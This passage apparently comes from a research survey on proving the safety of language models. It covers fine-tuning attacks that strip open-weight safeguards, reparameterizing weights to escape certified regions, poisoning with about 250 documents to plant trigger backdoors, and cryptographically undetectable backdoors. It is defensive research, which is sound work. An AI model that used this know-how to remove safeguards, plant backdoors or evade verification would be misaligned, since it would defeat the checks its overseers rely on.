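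Smaller changes can be about as harmful as larger ones. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the safeguards of 21 open-weight language models and scored the results from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more convincing and specific help with harmful requests. Scores averaged 0.81 after harmful training with adapters and 0.82 after harmful training of all the weights.

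A certificate for low-rank changes would also exclude most full fine-tuning. When Altaf fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on instructions, the rank of the weight change was about 97% of the maximum by a simple count, and the strongest direction accounted for only 4.2% of the change's squared length.

Limiting the number of examples doesn't limit how far the weights can move either, because training can reuse the examples. The clipping bound is the same for 100 steps on ten examples as for 100 steps on a thousand. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, and the model scored 0.93.

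### The same function with different weights

Distances and step counts also depend on how the model is parameterized. The function f(x) = a·b·x returns its input unchanged both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the two settings are about 9 apart. A certificate with a radius of 1 around the first setting does not cover the second, even though both give the same outputs.

The distance to a harmful change also depends on the form. If an output of 1.5x is unacceptable, the shortest change that produces it from a = b = 1 is about 0.32 long. From a = 10 and b = 0.1, adding 0.05 to b is enough.

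Training speed differs even more. A plain gradient step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so its effect on the product ab is roughly proportional to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so at the same learning rate the second model's output changes about 50 times as fast.

In large networks, too, different weights can compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Language models have similar symmetries. A certificate remains valid for the developer's original weights, and a provider can keep using them. But someone who has downloaded the model can switch to equivalent weights outside the certified region before training.

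### Can a developer certify slow relearning?

A developer could try to prove that making a model unsafe takes many updates, rather than that the model stays safe. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate of tamper resistance as a lower bound on the number of updates that any attack in a stated family needs to bring the attacker's loss down to a chosen level. If the loss starts above that level, every attack needs at least one update, so only a bound above one is informative.

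A certified radius and a clipping limit together give a similar bound. If plain steps have length at most 0.00001, an attacker needs at least 380 of them to move Qwen2.5-7B by its certified radius of 0.0038, so the average safety score under noise can't fall below 50% in fewer steps. If the family also includes Adam at the same learning rate, one step can cover 230 times the certified radius, and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of plain steps with a high enough learning rate. The certificate is useful only if someone can enforce the limit on step size.

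Other researchers have tried to make harmful training slow without controlling the attacker's steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, examine this idea using standard results about how fast training can proceed. A developer has three main options:

- Trap training at a poor solution. Such traps seem to be rare in large networks, and finding one is computationally intractable.
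- Start training far from any harmful solution. Pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many new tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked.
- Make the loss curve more sharply around the released weights. Training then needs smaller steps to avoid becoming unstable.

They show that a developer can make the loss much more sharply curved while leaving the model's outputs essentially unchanged. When they tested a strong enough version of this defence, ordinary training broke down before the models relearned harmful abilities. When they varied the learning rate, all ten earlier defences they tested against relearning failed under ordinary fine-tuning.

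But Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training with extra computation that grows only linearly with the size of the model. In their experiments, this extra computation grew with the logarithm of the factor the developer had used to strengthen the defence, so squaring that factor would only about double it. Under standard assumptions about the network, the limit applies to a broad class of methods that slow training, so they conclude that stronger protection will need a different principle.

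A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or erase it from the model afterwards, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model again. Rosati and colleagues prove in their paper on information removal that the absence of this knowledge can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

In their counterexample, the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer equals x, and the model is f(x) = a·x with a = 0. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. A single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

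The function a·b·x shows that the opposite can happen too. When a = 0, the output is always 0 and the model contains no information about the task, whether b is 1 or 0. If b = 1, one step is again enough to relearn the task, but if b = 0, both gradients are zero and plain gradient descent never changes the weights.

A similar effect appeared in two published models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. After the same amount of retraining, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model in an equivalent form before retraining, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model instead could make it relearn more slowly than the filtered one. So at least part of the apparent protection depended on how the developers had written the weights.

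Filtering can still make attacks harder in practice. To certify this, a developer would have to bound how much progress an attacker can make throughout every permitted training run. Rosati and colleagues suggest that such a proof would need limits on step size and control over how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes during training. A developer can't establish these by measuring only the released model.

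### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

A provider that runs the training can enforce the limits in the table, choose the optimiser, and add the noise that a smoothing certificate requires, all without relying on the customer's honesty.

The provider has to measure every change from the original checkpoint. If it lets each job move the weights by 0.001 from where the previous job left them, ten jobs could move them by 0.01, where the guaranteed safety score for Qwen2.5-7B is only 2%.

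Providers can also use constraints without a proof. AsFT adds a penalty for weight changes that depart from the direction of the model's original safety training. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with fine-tuning datasets in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. After AsFT, the model gave unsafe responses to an average of 4.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and was about as accurate on the new task. However, fine-tuning can still make a penalized change if it reduces the loss on the training data by more than the penalty adds.

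Once weights are released, a limit on fine-tuning can only be an assumption about the attacker. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can't reliably recall published weights or monitor how people use them. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

If so, nobody can achieve what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls strong resistance, in which no amount of training makes the model unacceptably harmful. The paper's weaker standard requires only that reaching that level of harm take more training steps than the attacker can run.

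A dollar budget is the most natural way to describe such an attacker, but also the hardest to use in a proof. The developer would have to convert the money into training steps and the steps into weight changes, assuming the cheapest optimiser and the form of the model most favourable to the attacker. The proof would also have to cover attacks that need no training, such as those in TamperBench that alter the model's internal values while it is running.

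Defences without certificates don't fill this gap. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of each attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. All 21 models, including five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and others, which found that researchers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when independent teams test them.

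Some defences help against a weaker attacker. In one test, Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A provider could enforce the step limit, but it could keep harmful examples to 2% only if it could recognise them. When the researchers removed both limits, every defended model in this test scored at least 0.82.

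## Scaling the guarantees to large language models

A provider that limits fine-tuning still needs a proof that works on a model with billions of weights. If strangers wrote the original training data, the guarantee also has to allow for poisoned documents among trillions of tokens. And someone has to define acceptable behaviour precisely enough for a verifier to check.

### The largest networks in the verification competition

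Verification over inputs alone is the easier case, so it gives an idea of how large a network today's tools can attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 round of an annual competition where researchers compare their tools. The table shows some of the networks from that round.

| Network | Weights | Input values that can vary |
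|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks its images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Lattice networks, a special fully connected type | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

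The largest network, VGG-16, has about 1/55 as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B. The number of weights is a poor measure of how difficult a problem is, though. The biggest lattice network has 67 million weights, but many are zero and only two input values can vary. The VGG-16 problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them.

The competition uses much smaller versions of transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two main ones have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers shrank them because full-sized transformers are so hard to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but this is little evidence of how the tools would perform on larger networks, since the designers adapt the problems to the tools.

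Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to single layers of several language models, mainly GPT-2. They checked whether the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a layer behave like that layer on rephrased inputs. They could not carry a set of rephrased inputs through the whole model, so they built a separate set for each layer from sample sentences.

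One proposed way to connect the layers is to verify each block over a box of inputs, then prove that its outputs fit inside the next block's box. This hasn't worked yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified sets were about five times too small.

Some of the properties may also be false, in which case more computing power can't help prove them. For example, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

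Some guarantees for full-sized language models certify a filter wrapped around the model, some are statistical and apply to a population of prompts, and others come from enforcing explicit rules on the model's actions while it runs. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that none of them cover the network's worst case.

### What attention adds

Attention lets each token in a text gather information from other tokens. The current token produces a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can look at produces a key and a value. Multiplying the query by key j gives a score sⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

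aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The output is the average of the values, with aⱼ as the share for token j.

The query and the keys both depend on the input, so computing each attention score means multiplying unknown values together, as in any network with uncertain weights.

Suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key both equal x, a number between −1 and 1. The score is x², so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation treats the two copies of x as unrelated, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. If there is one other token, with a score of 0, the first token's true share of the attention is between 0.5 and 0.73, but the computed range is 0.27 to 0.73.

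Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that this product, not the softmax, makes attention hard to verify. If the query can vary and each token lies in a box, finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, an efficient method finds this worst case exactly.

Ataei also gives a certificate that accounts for how the scores and values vary together. Halving the permitted input change cuts the certificate's error to about a quarter but only halves the range over which the output can move, so the certificate is relatively more accurate for small changes. On GPT-2 small's heads, it was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN. But each certificate covers only changes made directly to one head's inputs, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads across 12 layers.

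*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes more precise linear bounds for the same product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says that an existing bound may be too loose for real-world models.

These methods assume fixed weights. If fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, the attention scores contain products of two unknowns even when the prompt is fixed. From the second layer on, the tokens' internal values are also uncertain, so a score can contain products of four unknowns.

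### Slow proofs and loose bounds

More computing power helps when a proof exists but takes a long time to find. It doesn't help when the bounds are too loose.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes a small example with a recurrent language model that reads text one character at a time. On six samples, interval propagation certified nothing once the changed input was 128 or more characters away from the prediction, and a faster computer would not have helped. A method that tracks relations between values still certified a radius of 0.042 to 0.115 at 1,024 characters, but took 135 seconds, compared with 3 for interval propagation. Even these better bounds may be very loose, because an attack in an earlier run found no harmful change within a radius of 10 at distances of 8 or more characters.

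Memory also limits scaling, and some ways of reducing its use loosen the bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes two ways to split the work between two graphics processors. One nearly halved peak memory in a test, but it had to use interval propagation for some intermediate bounds, which changed the bounds of a six-layer network by more than 700. The other gave identical bounds but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

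AI has already made verifiers faster to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to create a tool called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results from it. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, so it shows that AI can make good verification software quickly, not that the bounds have improved.

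AI might also discover tighter bounds, but it can't prove a false property. Verifying a ReLU network with fixed weights is co-NP-complete, so some safe networks have no short proof that they are safe unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Trained networks may be easier to verify than these worst cases.

### Why 250 documents matter more than a percentage

Even a perfect verifier for weights would not address poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times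 as much clean data as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. By our arithmetic, 0.1% of this model's data would be about 155,000 such documents, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. A developer who believed an attack required 0.1% would badly underestimate the risk.

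Percentages can also make certificates hard to compare. A guarantee against poisoning 0.001% of the tokens would cover about 1,550 of these documents in the largest model's training data, but only about 70 in the smallest model's. It would therefore rule out the attack on the largest model but not on the smallest.

The certificates for pre-training cover far fewer than 250 poisoned documents. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee becomes vacuous by 13 poisoned sequences if the harm from each sequence adds up, and 250 of these documents would fill about 410 of its sequences. Ghitu and Wicker's vote on tool calls was certified against a median of 249 changes, but only changes to the fine-tuning data.

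Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset.

Later experiments show that 250 is not a universal number:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in the behaviour of an AI agent with 4 billion weights. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised this to between 20% and 24% after further training. Each setting had only one training run.
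- Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to make models favour a chosen subject. Here the percentage did matter. An attack with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.
- *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can strengthen an attack. The attack was meant to make models answer Michael in German. Gemma-3-4b-it never did so after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone. With Qwen3-8B, 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

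If more poison can make an attack fail, as in the last result, then passing a test against the largest permitted attack doesn't show that a model would withstand a smaller one. A certificate for "at most k" poisoned examples has to cover every number up to k.

A developer also has to decide whether the poisoning budget counts altered web pages or poisoned training documents, because the same number describes a very different attacker in each case. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. Getting 250 poisoned documents into that data would therefore require altering 100,000 to 1 million pages, which automated commenting could do.

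### What sharded pre-training would cost

A vote over shards could in principle withstand 250 poisoned documents. We calculate that surviving 250 additions requires a lead of 501 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, they must all agree.

If the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model were divided into 501 shards, each shard would have about 519 million tokens. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. By that rule, each shard would suit a model with 26 million weights, 500 times smaller than the original. Training all 501 models would take little computation, but a vote among such weak models would be a poor substitute for the large one.

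To keep models of the original size, the developer would need 260 billion tokens for each shard, or 130 trillion in total, which is ten times as much data as VaultGemma used. Training would take 501 times the computation. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens would be enough to train 501 models with about 1.3 billion weights each. The developer would then have to run all 501 to choose each token.

Unanimous votes are unlikely in ordinary writing, where several next words may be equally good. If the winning token usually got 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the developer would need 716 shards, each with even less data.

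The proof for the vote may greatly underestimate how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, because it assumes that one can control a model. If corrupting each model took 250 documents, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control 251 of the 501 models. But a developer can't certify this larger number without proving that fewer than 250 documents can never corrupt a model. Abstract Gradient Training and similar methods have so far proved such limits only for small networks.

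If Wang and colleagues' conjecture is right, and the number of clean examples a task requires stays the same, the best possible learner can tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. Ordinary training showed no such benefit in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so there may be room to improve on it.

### What the proof would have to say

Even with unlimited computing power, developers would still have to decide what to prove. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a fixed change to the output, such as inserting a certain word, from attacks that change its meaning, such as adding an insult. A developer can specify the first kind of change exactly, but recognising the second requires a function that judges the text, such as one that decides whether it contains an insult.

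The competition's sentence classifiers show how proofs usually account for meaning. One of them must recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase that nobody generated might fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

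For open-ended answers, a developer could use a second network J that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The specification might be

∀θ′ ∈ R, ∀x ∈ X : J(x, f(x, θ′)) ≤ 0.1

where f(x, θ′) is now the complete response to request x. To conclude that the responses are harmless, the developer would also have to prove that J never gives a low score to a harmful response that one of these models could produce. That proof needs a definition of "harmful", which is what J was meant to replace. High average accuracy for J isn't enough, because fine-tuning could lead a model to the rare responses that J gets wrong.

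Draganov and colleagues provide a real example of a proxy failing. To make models favour the United Kingdom, they trained them on innocuous examples, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, after removing every example that mentioned the country or that an AI judge found biased towards it. The models still came to favour the UK. A proof that no training example mentioned the UK would have been correct, but it would not have established anything about the models' preferences.

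A certificate of honesty would need even more. The developer would have to specify:

- which inputs it covers, including ones nobody has tested
- how to work out what the model believes from its internal values
- how to work out what its answer claims
- which differences between belief and claim count as dishonest, including misleading statements that are literally true

The method for reading beliefs would also have to work for every weight setting in the region. A method fitted to the original model might measure something else after fine-tuning.

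Ladner and Althoff describe how a proof about such a method could mislead. If an interpretation tool always reported the same harmless concepts, whatever the model was doing, a verifier could prove that rephrasing a request never changes the tool's reports, even though they would contain no information about the model. For their retrained tool on GPT-2, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest concepts would survive rephrasing.

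A goal is even harder to specify, because it concerns what the model would try to achieve in situations that may never have occurred. Someone would have to describe those situations and predict the effects of the model's actions. SafeAdapt could guarantee safe actions in a grid world because a program could list every dangerous state, but nobody can write such a list for the situations a general-purpose model might face.

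### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes making these assumptions explicit. Its approach combines a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

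This allows properties to be stated that can't be expressed as tests on text alone, such as "this plan won't overload the power grid". The verifier might also check each action a language model proposes, which would avoid verifying the language model itself.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof covers only the world model. If the model leaves out a chemical reaction or a human response, the action can cause harm even if the proof is correct. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model systems such as the human body, or measure their current state, precisely enough. The approach looks more promising for systems that engineers already model well. Applying it to persuasion or biological research would require much better models of people and living things.

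### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer may also try to deceive the verifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly plants a backdoor in it.

One method adds a digital signature check to the classifier. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester who lacks the key and can only query the classifier has no efficient way to find such an input. Someone who examined the network's weights might still notice the check.

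Another method hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to start training, so even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for certain simple networks built from random features, under standard cryptographic assumptions, but not for language models.

This second result limits what a certificate can do. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored classifier can be built so that no efficient method can distinguish it from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example nearby. A sound verifier must reject the backdoored classifier. If the verifier were also fast and accepted the robust one, it would be an efficient way to distinguish them, which contradicts the theorem. So for these networks, any fast and sound verifier that sees only the finished model must also reject almost all the robust classifiers.

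Despite this result, a very slow verifier might still work. An honest developer could also prove where its random numbers came from, or keep a record of the training for others to check. In later work, Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The theorem applies to an attacker who controls the training, not to an outsider who can only add poisoned data. Wurm points out that it covers particular planted backdoors and doesn't establish how hard detection is in the worst case.

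### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A developer who wants a network verified can make the verifier's job easier, for example by explaining how the network works and basing the proof on that explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list.

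The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. A list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, can take about 16.8 million forms, and each extra number multiplies that total by 64. A shorter proof uses the network's method of finding the largest number, in which attention favours larger numbers and the network copies the one that gets the most attention. The verifier can check these two steps separately, then bound how often the rest of the network could change the answer.

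Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate explanation of the model gave a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length. They also identified an obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models. Every explanation leaves small errors with no visible pattern, and a sound proof must cover the worst case, in which all these errors add up.

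In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to small networks that learn operations from abstract algebra. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These tasks have exact answers, so the specification was easy to write.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's interpretation networks with a penalty on the range of errors that a verifier couldn't rule out. The guaranteed limit on its error fell by about 90%.

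For whole networks, this kind of training can lower accuracy. One image classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate brightness changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel, classified 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certificate for 66%. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% correctly and had a certificate for 35%. Verification remained slow for some networks trained this way. Across six of them, the competition's winning tool left 5% of 60,000 problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.
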